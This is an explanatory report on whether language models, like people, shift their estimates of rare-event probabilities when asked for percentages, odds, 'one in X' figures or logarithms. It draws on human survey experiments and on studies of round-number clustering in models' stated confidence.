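# Whether language models give consistent tiny probabilities in percentages, odds and logarithms

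## Percentages, odds and logarithms as ways to write one probability

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an event is. The same probability can be written as a 5% chance, a 1 in 20 chance, odds of 19 to 1 against, or a base-10 logarithm of about −1.3. Language models will give estimates in any of these formats when asked. Someone who asks a model for the chance of a reactor accident or a fatal drug reaction presumably wants the same probability whether they ask for a percentage or for odds.

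People's probability estimates often depend on the format used. In one survey, changing the format and examples moved the median estimate of human extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. It is less clear whether language models shift in the same way. No published experiment seems to have asked models about the same rare events in percentages, odds and logarithms, so much of the evidence has to come from related tasks.

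In this report, a stated probability is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely something is, as distinct from the probabilities the model assigns internally to its next words. The report covers stated probabilities of events in the world. How often a model itself produces a rare output is a separate problem, which *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) posed and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses for outputs as rare as one in a billion.

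### The conversions

A probability of 0.00005 is 0.005% as a percentage and 1 in 20,000 in the "1 in X" format. Odds compare the cases in which an event happens with the cases in which it does not. An event with this probability happens in one of 20,000 equally likely cases and not in the other 19,999, so its odds are 1 to 19,999 in favour, or 19,999 to 1 against.

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. Since 10⁻² is 0.01, the logarithm of a 1% chance is −2. For a probability of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, it is −4.30. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which uses the base e (about 2.718) instead of 10. They equal 0 at a probability of 50% and fall without limit as the probability approaches 0. At 1 in 20,000 they are −9.90. Statisticians like log-odds because evidence that multiplies the odds by a given factor adds a fixed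 amount to the log-odds.

| Format | From the probability p | Back to p | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 100 × p | percentage / 100 | 0.005% |
| "1 in X" | X = 1/p | 1/X | 1 in 20,000 |
| Odds in favour (o) | p/(1−p) | o/(1+o) | 1 to 19,999 |
| Odds against (a) | (1−p)/p | 1/(1+a) | 19,999 to 1 |
| Base-10 logarithm (s) | log₁₀ p | 10^s | −4.30 |
| Log-odds (L) | ln(p/(1−p)) | 1/(1+e^(−L)) | −9.90 |

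"1 in 100" is a probability of 1%, while "1 to 100" means one case for and 100 against, which is 1 in 101. People ignore the difference in casual speech, and it hardly matters near zero. At 1 in 20,000, confusing the two changes the probability by about one part in 20,000. So if a forecaster answers 1% in one format and 1 in a million in another, loose use of the word "odds" cannot explain the gap. Reversing the odds causes a much larger error, since 19,999 to 1 in favour is a 99.995% chance. Mistaking the base of a logarithm also matters. The natural log-odds of 1 in 20,000 are −9.90, and a reader who takes that figure for a base-10 logarithm will arrive at roughly 1 in 8 billion.

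The gap between two small probabilities is easiest to measure in factors of ten, by subtracting one base-10 logarithm from the other. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance are two factors of ten apart, while a 1% chance and a 0.005% chance are about 2.3 apart.

### Where small numbers become awkward

In early 2025, astronomers were tracking an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had some chance of hitting Earth in 2032. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, on 18 February. Five days later it was 1 in 26,000, and by 13 March it was 1 in 5 million. Rounded to whole percentages, the three estimates are 3%, 0% and 0%, which hides the second drop, by a factor of almost 200. Their base-10 logarithms are −1.5, −4.4 and −6.7.

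The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 200 times the 1-in-20,000 risk. Decimals can express the smaller risk if the form accepts them and the writer counts the zeros correctly. Dropping the percent sign from 0.005% overstates the risk a hundredfold, because the bare number 0.005 means 0.5%. For this reason, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, suggest that frequencies such as "1 in 20,000 people" may work better than percentages for chances below 1%.

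Some forms do not accept decimals that small. The forecasting platform Metaculus takes probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody can enter 0.005% there. It also runs forecasting bots built on language models. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus published the prompt for these bots, which ends with a line requesting "Probability: ZZ%", 0–100, and that line doesn't mention decimals. Metaculus reports that the prompt has stayed generally the same since 2024. A template in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update their probabilities, also specifies a percentage from 0 to 100 but adds "decimals allowed", which permits an answer of 0.005% without suggesting it.

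The scale used to write a probability can also influence the answer by supplying an anchor, a number stated or implied in the question that pulls the answer towards it without being evidence. AGB, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected this effect in arguments about humanity's long-term survival, where people often find it hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity will last less than a billion years. AGB argued that if people wrote probabilities in basis points (hundredths of a percent), as in finance, their stock figure for something very unlikely might be one basis point, a hundred times smaller than 1%. A commenter objected that the reluctance to go beyond 99% has nothing to do with the unit, because the burden of proof grows as one approaches certainty and 99% already demands a good argument. AGB then asked what would lead the commenter to stop at about 990,000 (99%)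 if everyone counted in millionths.

A forecaster who never goes below 1% when answering in percentages may be cautious or may be anchored to that number, and the percentages alone cannot show which. A floor the forecaster has reasons for should remain when the answers are given as odds or logarithms, while one caused by anchoring should not.

The "1 in X" format can express arbitrarily small probabilities because X has no upper limit. However, the values that come to mind most easily are probably round ones, such as 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, which are a factor of ten apart. A larger X also means a smaller risk, and Schneider and colleagues warn that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the 700 indicates the greater danger.

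Each factor of ten is one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which makes tiny risks easy to compare, but a small error in the logarithm changes the probability a lot. Writing −5.3 instead of −4.3 turns 1 in 20,000 into 1 in 200,000, and even rounding −4.3 to −4 doubles the risk.

Ritchie (2005) nonetheless proposed logarithms for the general public in *The Improbability Scale*. The scale is defined as IS = −log₁₀ p, so certainty scores 0 and most risks of interest score between 0 and 10. Ritchie meant readers to learn the scale from familiar events: 2.6 for one's birthday falling tomorrow, 5.4 for being struck by lightning within a year, and 8.1 for winning the Powerball jackpot. The 1-in-20,000 risk scores 4.3. Scores for independent events add up, so a lightning strike on one's birthday scores 8.0, about as improbable as winning the jackpot.

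*Risk language and dialects*, a 1997 *BMJ* paper, proposed an earlier scale that runs in the opposite direction from Ritchie's. It scores certainty as 10 and a 1-in-10-billion risk as 0, so 1 in 1,000 is a 7 and 1 in a million is a 4. On Ritchie's scale, a 7 is 1 in 10 million. A bare "7" could therefore mean either of two probabilities that differ by a factor of 10,000, so anyone who asks a model for a score on a logarithmic scale should specify which scale. The *BMJ* paper also matches its steps to communities, so that a 1-in-100 risk affects about one person in a street and a 1-in-10,000 risk about one in a small town. It defends whole-number steps on the ground that risk measurements are often accurate only to within a factor of ten, which would make finer figures spurious. This reasoning also holds for most estimates near 1 in 20,000, whatever their source.

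The paper added that such scales would need testing. Later evidence suggests that people struggle with logarithms, though it concerns charts more than single numbers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear axes. It also cites work in which engineering students had particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 21 of 29 participants, including health professionals, found a logarithmic scale confusing or thought it represented the risks unfairly.

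Language models may not share these difficulties, since converting a logarithm is easy arithmetic for them. But a model that can correctly convert 0.005% to a logarithm might still give a different probability when asked for a logarithm than when asked for a percentage.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Format consistency means giving answers that convert to the same probability whichever format the question requests. It is easily confused with ranking risks correctly, with accuracy, and with stability when a prompt is repeated. Suppose that three hazards have yearly probabilities of 1 in 200, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. A model asked for percentages answers 5%, 2% and 1%. Asked for the "1 in X" format, it answers 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, and it gives the same answers every time. The model is consistent across formats, ranks the hazards correctly and gives stable answers,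 but it overstates the probability of the rarest hazard by a factor of 200.

The accuracy of a single forecast is hard to judge, because a 1-in-20,000 estimate is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Researchers therefore look at calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 0.005% to each of 20,000 unrelated events, about one should happen. Tail calibration is calibration among forecasts very close to 0 or 1, which for rare risks mostly means forecasts below 1%.

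A model can rank probabilities well without being well calibrated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that models ranked scientific hypotheses better than chance but were systematically underconfident about them. The paper then applied Platt rescaling, which stretches and shifts all of a model's log-odds by the same rule. This greatly improved calibration and, as the method guarantees, left the ranking unchanged. For example, subtracting 5.31 from the log-odds of every answer turns a stated 1% into 0.005% but keeps the risks in the same order. Rescaling can therefore correct answers that are consistently too high, but not a mistake about which of two hazards is more likely.

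Stability under repetition is a weaker property than format consistency. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study of models' willingness to gamble, distinguishes the two. It defines "sampling stability" as how little the answer varies when the identical prompt is run again, and "perturbation stability" as how little it varies across versions of the prompt that ought to make no difference. One of its rewordings replaces a "50% chance of 20 Tokens" with "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens". This changes the format, but at an even chance, where the awkwardness of writing probabilities near zero doesn't arise.

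Psychologists have long made the same distinction under the names test-retest and parallel-forms reliability, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies it to language models. It warns that researchers should repeat their prompts even at a temperature of 0, the setting that minimises randomness in a model's choice of words, because numerical noise and unannounced model updates can still change the output. Without repeats, a tenfold gap between an answer in percentages and one in odds might only reflect how much the percentage varies from run to run.

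A model can also give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) ran each of its scenarios ten times and counted how often a model chose the same verbal description of a likelihood. It then checked whether the model's words kept their order, counting a violation wherever a model used "likely" for a lower value than "unlikely". It found the models consistent but miscalibrated, where "miscalibrated" refers to this ordering of words and not to how often events happened.

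For rare events, consistency across formats is easier to test than calibration because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If a model gives 1% in one format and 1 in a million in another for the same event, at least one answer is off by a factor of 100 or more, whatever the true probability. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a model that answered 1% to every question about risk, in every format, would be perfectly consistent.

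## How people's estimates change with the format

Whether a model's inconsistency is human-like depends on how people's estimates change with the format, and the evidence on that is patchy. The best-known result, the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to get better forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The participants, who included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts, estimated the chances of human extinction and of lesser catastrophes (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*).

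### The tournament's public survey

The institute also put similar questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These estimates were lower than the earlier ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

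The ratio between the two risks hardly changed with the format. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI in percentages, and twice as high in the "1 in X" format. Two medians are weak evidence, but an older experiment with 20 causes of death, described below, also found that the format changed people's estimates but had little effect on how the risks compared.

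Argument changed people's estimates much less than the new question did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. Karger, the institute's research director, gave figures for extinction caused by AI in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Over the tournament, the experts' estimate halved from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

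### Format or examples

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The order may also have mattered, because participants had already answered in percentages, and some may have taken the second request, which came with a list of very rare events, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

In an online discussion of the result, one commenter expected most of the effect to remain with hardly any examples, because people usually see percentages for events in the 5–95% range, such as elections, and "1 in a million" when they read about lotteries. To this commenter, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of extinction risk and 1 in 1,000 felt like a high one, although they are equal. Someone who only wants to convey "possible, but extremely unlikely" could therefore write very different probabilities in the two formats. Another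 commenter thought a list of rare events would be the stronger anchor and proposed giving rare examples in percentages and common ones, such as a die landing on five, in the "1 in X" format.

The institute has since tested part of this. Karger told Rodriguez that it surveyed the public again using a list without the lowest reference probabilities, and several participants chose the lowest number still on it. Karger gave no count and was unsure whether these people were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their figure depends on where the researcher ended the list. If many participants in the original follow-up did something similar, the median of 1 in 15 million is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

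Examples can give people useful information as well as anchor their estimates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and moved to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of about 1 in 50,000. The example improved this estimate, raising it more than tenfold, but Karger cautioned that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

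The lightning figure helped because Rodriguez had some idea of how stings compare with lightning. Few people have a similar sense of whether human extinction is more likely than a death by lightning, so the same list is less informative for extinction. Its main effect may be to suggest what size of number the researcher expects.

### Whether experts would shift as much

The follow-up tested only the public, but the estimates that people cite in debates about extinction usually come from experts. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about its tournament report, an employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had carefully formed views on these risks and superforecasters should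 be more fluent in probabilities than the average graduate.

The commenter who had raised the issue agreed about the direction but replied that an effect much smaller than six factors of ten could still be large. Suppose a switch to "1 in X" lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three factors of ten and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% about 1 in 170,000. Both groups would have shifted far less than the public, but their estimates would no longer support the same conclusions, and the experts would now be the more optimistic group.

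Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the alternative question on experts or superforecasters, and no later test seems to have appeared. Their skill at ordinary forecasting gives some reason to expect steadier answers from them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well and that both substantially outperformed educated members of the public. But someone can forecast near-term events well without a firm sense of the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

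Knowledge of a subject may not help much with this. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland and people who use their forecasts to estimate the probability that someone crossing a slope would trigger an avalanche. The forecasters' estimates varied widely and resembled the users' estimates. Both groups tended to overestimate the probability and to underestimate how steeply it rises from one danger level to the next.

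### Four ways to ask how deadly an illness is

An experiment from around 1980 gives a cleaner view of format, because nobody in it saw a list of rare events. The researchers, whose work the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA supported, asked 158 people about the lethality of 20 causes of death, meaning the share of those afflicted in a year who die. Each participant answered one of four versions of the question. For influenza, these were:

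- **Death rate:** of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
- **Number died:** 80 million people had influenza last year. How many died of it?
- **Survivors per death:** for each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- **Number survived:** 5,000 people die of influenza in a normal year. How many have it and survive?

Anyone with a firm belief about how lethal influenza is could answer all four versions. In the survivors-per-death version, the answer is the odds against dying. The researchers converted every answer into deaths per 100,000 people afflicted and took the geometric mean of each group's answers, which limits the influence of a few extreme responses. The table shows five of the 20 causes, with rates from public health statistics in the last column.

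| Cause | Number survived | Death rate | Number died | Survivors per death | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 511 | 393 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 5,666 | 487 | 101 | 52 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,813 | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 2,500 |
| Heart attacks | 27,477 | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 16,250 |
| Cancer | 21,749 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 37,500 |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate is about 210 times the lowest. The survivors-per-death group typically answered that around 760 people survive for each one who dies, when the statistics implied about five. Influenza's recorded lethality was 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 17,000, which makes it the case closest to a 1-in-20,000 risk. The number-died group was exactly right on average, while the number-survived group's estimate was about 1 in 200.

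Yet the groups largely agreed about which causes were deadlier. The rank correlations between their estimates, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation, ran from 0.72 to 0.83, and those with the official statistics ran from 0.82 to 0.86. Rankings alone hide both the size of people's errors and the effect of the question's format. Individual answers were typically wrong by a factor of 10 to 13 in three of the groups and by a factor of 33 in the survivors-per-death group. Some of the statistics were doubtful too, because it is not always clear which condition caused a death, as when high blood pressure leads to a fatal heart attack. But errors in the statistics cannot explain why the groups differed from one another.

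The most useful comparison of formats is between the death-rate and survivors-per-death groups, because the other two groups learned how many people fell ill or died, which might have changed their beliefs. The two groups compared here had both read the overall US death rate beforehand, worded to match their own question (the death-rate group saw "about 884 per 100,000 people"). The survivors-per-death group still gave lower estimates for all 20 causes. The gap ranged from a factor of about 2 for mumps to 200 for car accidents, with a median of about 11.

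The effect is in the same direction as in the tournament survey, where a format close to odds also went with lower estimates, but it is much smaller. The typical gap is a factor of ten, compared with about a million in the survey. This suggests that format alone would not have lowered the public's estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The comparison is only a rough guide, because people have some experience of influenza and car accidents but none of human extinction, so format may change their estimates of extinction much more. The older experiment changed whether people had to count survivors or deaths, as well as the numerical format.

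It also doesn't show that odds-like questions make people underestimate rare risks in particular. The survivors-per-death group underestimated the lethality of 17 of the 20 causes, but the three exceptions, dental problems, influenza and mumps, were the least lethal. The group overestimated all three, but still came closer to the statistics than the death-rate group did. Its worst errors were on conditions that often kill, for which the right answer was a small number of survivors per death.

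The lethality experiment suggests that the format might affect whether people usually overstate or understate tiny probabilities. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris post, Stan Pinsent suspected that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than to make the opposite mistake, because 0.001% already seems to cover the most unlikely events. That is plausible for percentages but might not hold for another format.

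A second experiment, using ten of the 20 causes and new participants, produced the same ordering of the four methods, with the number-survived group highest and the survivors-per-death group lowest. Gaps of 25-fold for a single cause were not unusual, but the rank correlations between groups were again fairly high, at 0.56 to 0.77.

### Percentages and frequencies without examples

The avalanche study also separates the effect of format from that of examples, because participants saw no reference probabilities. Ebert and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts to one of three formats. One group gave the percentage chance that a person crossing a steep slope would trigger an avalanche, another said on how many of 100 such slopes this would happen, and the third said on how many of 100 days. Everyone answered for all five levels of the European danger scale, from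 "low" to "very high", on a slider from 0 to 100.

At the "low" level, answers in percentages differed significantly from answers in both frequency formats, while the two frequency formats did not differ detectably from each other. At "moderate", only the difference between percentages and days met the study's strict threshold for significance. The study found no significant differences at the three higher levels. Format therefore affected people's answers even without examples, and did so where they thought the risk was smallest. The effect was modest. By the study's measure of effect size, format accounted for roughly 6% to 11% of the variation at the "low" level.

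This evidence does not cover tiny probabilities, because the slider accepted only whole numbers and the median answer at the "low" level was 5.

Avalanche services intend the danger to rise exponentially, which would mean that the probability grows by about the same factor at each level. The users' median answers were 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90, so the factor fell from 4.4 at the first step to 1.3 at the last. Only about 11% of users gave answers whose increments kept growing from level to level, a looser test than a constant factor. Most people seem to have spread the five levels fairly evenly along the slider. Someone who does this with a list of risks will put the rarest ones far too high.

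### Why the answers move

One explanation is that people choose a number from the range that is familiar in each format. The even spacing on the avalanche slider fits this. So does an anecdote that Karger told about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a podcast host asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic and then gave a probability of about 15%. That may feel low as a percentage, but it is about one chance in seven.

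The lethality results loosely fit the same explanation. The survivors-per-death group's average answers for the 20 causes ranged from roughly 530 to 50,000 survivors, while the correct answers ranged from 1.8 for cancer to 162,500 for dental problems. Perhaps being asked how many people survive for each death leads people to expect a large number, so few are willing to write 2 or 5. The researchers did not test this idea. They considered anchoring, but their materials contained so many numbers that they could not tell which might have been the anchor.

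Another possibility is that people infer the expected answer from the information in the question. This is the natural explanation for why some participants chose the lowest number on the institute's list. It may also have affected the lethality experiment, since someone who learns that 80 million people had influenza may think of it as a common nuisance instead of a dangerous disease. But it cannot explain the gap between the death-rate and survivors-per-death groups unless the wording of the question alone hinted at an answer.

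People may also have trouble with large numbers. The number-survived question required the largest answers, up to 80 million for influenza. People who avoid such large numbers will report too few survivors and so overestimate lethality, as that group did for 15 of the 20 causes. But the researchers concluded that reluctance to use large numbers could not be the only cause, because the death-rate and survivors-per-death questions called for numbers of broadly similar size, yet the death-rate group tended to overestimate lethality while the survivors-per-death group underestimated it. They also rejected the idea that thinking about deaths raises estimates and thinking about survivors lowers them, because both the highest and the lowest estimates came from groups counting survivors.

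Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that people tend to overweight a near-zero probability when a question draws attention to it and to underweight or ignore it otherwise. This tendency could explain why 5% seems so high for extinction, but not why one version of the tournament survey produced a far lower number than the other, since both versions asked about extinction directly.

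These explanations raise the question of whether people have a single belief to report. The lethality researchers described two possibilities. People might have one coherent body of knowledge about how deadly a disease is and make errors in translating it into each format. Or they might know somewhat different things about death rates, survival rates and numbers of deaths, linked closely enough to give similar rankings but not similar levels. If the first account is right, an answer in one format is a distorted version of a real belief, and a better format would recover it. If the second is right, there may be no single probability behind the answers, and it would be a mistake to ask which format reveals what someone "really" thinks.

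In the second lethality experiment, the researchers investigated this further by telling participants the correct answers and testing their memory about an hour later. The survivors-per-death group improved most. Its median error fell from a factor of 10.5 to 2.6, level with the other groups, and it recalled 21% of the correct figures exactly, the highest share of any group. Yet participants had ranked its phrasing as less natural than either of the questions about deaths. Evidently, people can learn and remember figures well even in a format that produces poor estimates. The researchers thought it was probably impossible to determine which account is right for everyday knowledge of this kind.

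### Asking without requiring a tiny number

If people find it difficult to produce a very small number, researchers could avoid asking for one. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed comparisons, a method borrowed from the study of perception, in which a forecaster says whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested using the "1 in X" format, or asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a figure within that range. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would give the forecaster a probability, such as 1% or 0.1%, and ask for the number of deaths that has that chance of occurring. They also recommend breaking a compound event into a chain of conditional steps, each with a more manageable probability.

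Each of these methods could itself influence people's estimates. A comparison with lightning gives them a reference example, and a menu of ranges has a lowest option, which people may choose for the same reason some chose the lowest number on the institute's list. Turning the question round means forecasters don't have to write a tiny probability, but it assumes they understand what 0.1% means.

The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can make consistent judgements about tiny probabilities, and whether those judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Karger also described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability, using questions with known answers, such as how often lightning kills people. In September 2024, with a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking were producing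 more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. The institute does not appear to have published the results.

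## How reporting scales and example numbers shape a model's answer

One explanation for why people's estimates shift between formats is that each format has its own familiar numbers. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the same numbers are common in their training data. The way a model produces an answer may make those numbers even more likely to appear.

### How a model writes a probability

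A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model generates a stated probability in the same way as any other text, token by token, after any reasoning it has written.

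The internal probability of writing a particular number is therefore the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a model splits "0.01%" into "0", ".", "01" and "%", then:

P("0.01%") = P("0") × P("." | "0") × P("01" | "0.") × P("%" | "0.01")

The bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the question and any earlier reasoning. Suppose the reasoning supports a risk of about 0.01%. After "0.", the model could still produce "1", "5" or "001" instead of "01", all of which would make an ordinary-looking percentage. If it produces "1", the stated risk is ten times too high.

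Other formats settle the size of the number at a different point. "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 10,000,000" begin identically, and differ only in whether the model writes another ",000". In a base-10 logarithm, the digit after the minus sign fixes the order of magnitude, and −3, −4 and −5 look equally ordinary. Percentages should therefore drift up towards familiar values such as 0.1% or 1%, "1 in X" answers should cluster at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and logarithms should cluster at whole numbers with no strong upward pull. No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens.

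Reasoning might shrink the effect. A model that has already written "roughly 1 in 10,000 per year" only has to convert that figure for its last line. The requested format would then matter mainly if asking for a percentage led the model to reason in percentages from the start.

### The pull of round numbers

There is good evidence that stated probabilities cluster on round values. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) had three models sort items into two classes and state the probability of each class as a number from 0 to 1. Across 11 datasets, each model wrote only 16 to 23 distinct values, about as many as there are multiples of 0.05 in that range. The first digit after the decimal point varied widely, but most answers ended in 0 or 5.

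One of the three models, a version of Qwen, is open, so the researchers could read its internal probabilities. When it answered with the name of a class instead of a number, the probability it assigned to that word took 41,671 distinct values over the same datasets. Some of that detail may be noise, but much of it is clearly lost when the model writes a number instead.

The number of distinct scores barely changed when the researchers switched to a scale of 0 to 100 or showed the model 20 examples of high-precision scores. More detailed instructions raised Qwen's count from 28 to 179, but the scores became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen positive item scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one fell from 79% to 66%. Asking for four decimal places may therefore produce longer numbers that are no more informative.

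Beyazit and colleagues suggest that models round because they are trained on human writing, and people round. The idea is plausible, but their experiments did not vary the training data.

### What happens when the scale changes

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) varied the scale on which models rated their confidence. Six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions from three datasets: 1,000 on general knowledge, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 that invite common misconceptions. They rated their confidence in each answer as a whole number. Only the numbers at the two ends of the scale changed; the prompt always defined the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty.

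On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. These ratings look more like default responses than careful estimates.

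Dai and Wang then compared five scale lengths. They measured how well the ratings separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model performed on the questions. A score of 1 means the ratings capture all the available information, and a score of 0 means they carry none.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
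| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale did best for all six main models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, that Dai and Wang added as a check. The gains over 0–100 are modest, and some of the advantage may come from the measure, which counts a rating as "high" if it exceeds a cut-off such as 90% of the scale. On the 0–10 scale only a 10 exceeds that cut-off, while on the 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 do. But the 0–20 scale also did better on a different measure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and also fell for the other five main models.

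Raising the bottom of the scale had a more striking effect. A model that answers 95 on a scale of 0 to 100 should answer 98 on a scale of 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence. If it still answers 95, it is reporting 87.5% confidence. Starting the scale at 20 made little difference, but starting it at 60 made the ratings bunch near the top and separate right from wrong answers much less well. GPT-5.2's score for this separation fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Qwen3-30B's ratings, leaving out the most extreme 10%, covered only 3.1% of the available range.

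The models also kept using round numbers on scales with unusual limits. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 94.2% of the time on the 0–100 scale, 76.8% on a scale of 0 to 73, and 58.3% on a scale of 3 to 38, although only about a fifth of the whole numbers on each scale are multiples of five. On the 3 to 38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of the models' ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

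A number such as 95 seems to carry its own meaning, "fairly sure", which the prompt's definition only partly overrides. This could be a problem for logarithmic scales. On the *BMJ* scale described earlier, a 7 out of 10 stands for a risk of 1 in 1,000. A model that treats it as an ordinary rating out of 10 might give a 7 to something quite likely. Again, no one seems to have tested this.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often each number appears in training text. As support, they looked at the five most likely tokens when two open models were about to write a rating. Multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability on the 0–100 scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on the 0–20 scale. The preference is therefore already present in the models' internal probabilities and does not come from how the software picks a token, but these results don't show what causes it. The drop on the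 shorter scale is also ambiguous, because a model that is 95% confident should write 19 there, which isn't a multiple of five.

### From confidence to rare events

The experiment measured confidence in answers to test questions, which is a different task from forecasting a rare event. The models answered most questions correctly, and the ratings they gave most often were all 90 or above. Nobody has shown that the clustering at 95 and 100 also occurs at 5 and 0. Dai and Wang's advice to use a 0–20 scale doesn't work for rare risks, because the scale's smallest step above zero is 5%, which is 1,000 times a 1-in-20,000 risk.

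*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an example of low probability estimates. The prompt described a keen birdwatcher and asked GPT-6.1 how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck for a living and belonged to a local birdwatching club. The model answered 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates instead, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The prompt allowed decimals and the model used one, but all five estimates are familiar figures. Jhang included the example only to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how models usually behave.

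Jhang also ran a scale experiment using questions with correct probabilities. Four models, answering without extended reasoning, were given problems that require Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They answered on scales of 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. When the problem gave percentages, a number in the response exactly matched one in the prompt 31% of the time on the 0–100 scale, but only 1% or 2% of the time on the shorter scales. Even so, the average error was about 7 percentage points higher on the shorter scales. When the problem gave frequencies, the error was 8 points higher on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 points higher on the 0–15 scale than on the 0–100 scale.

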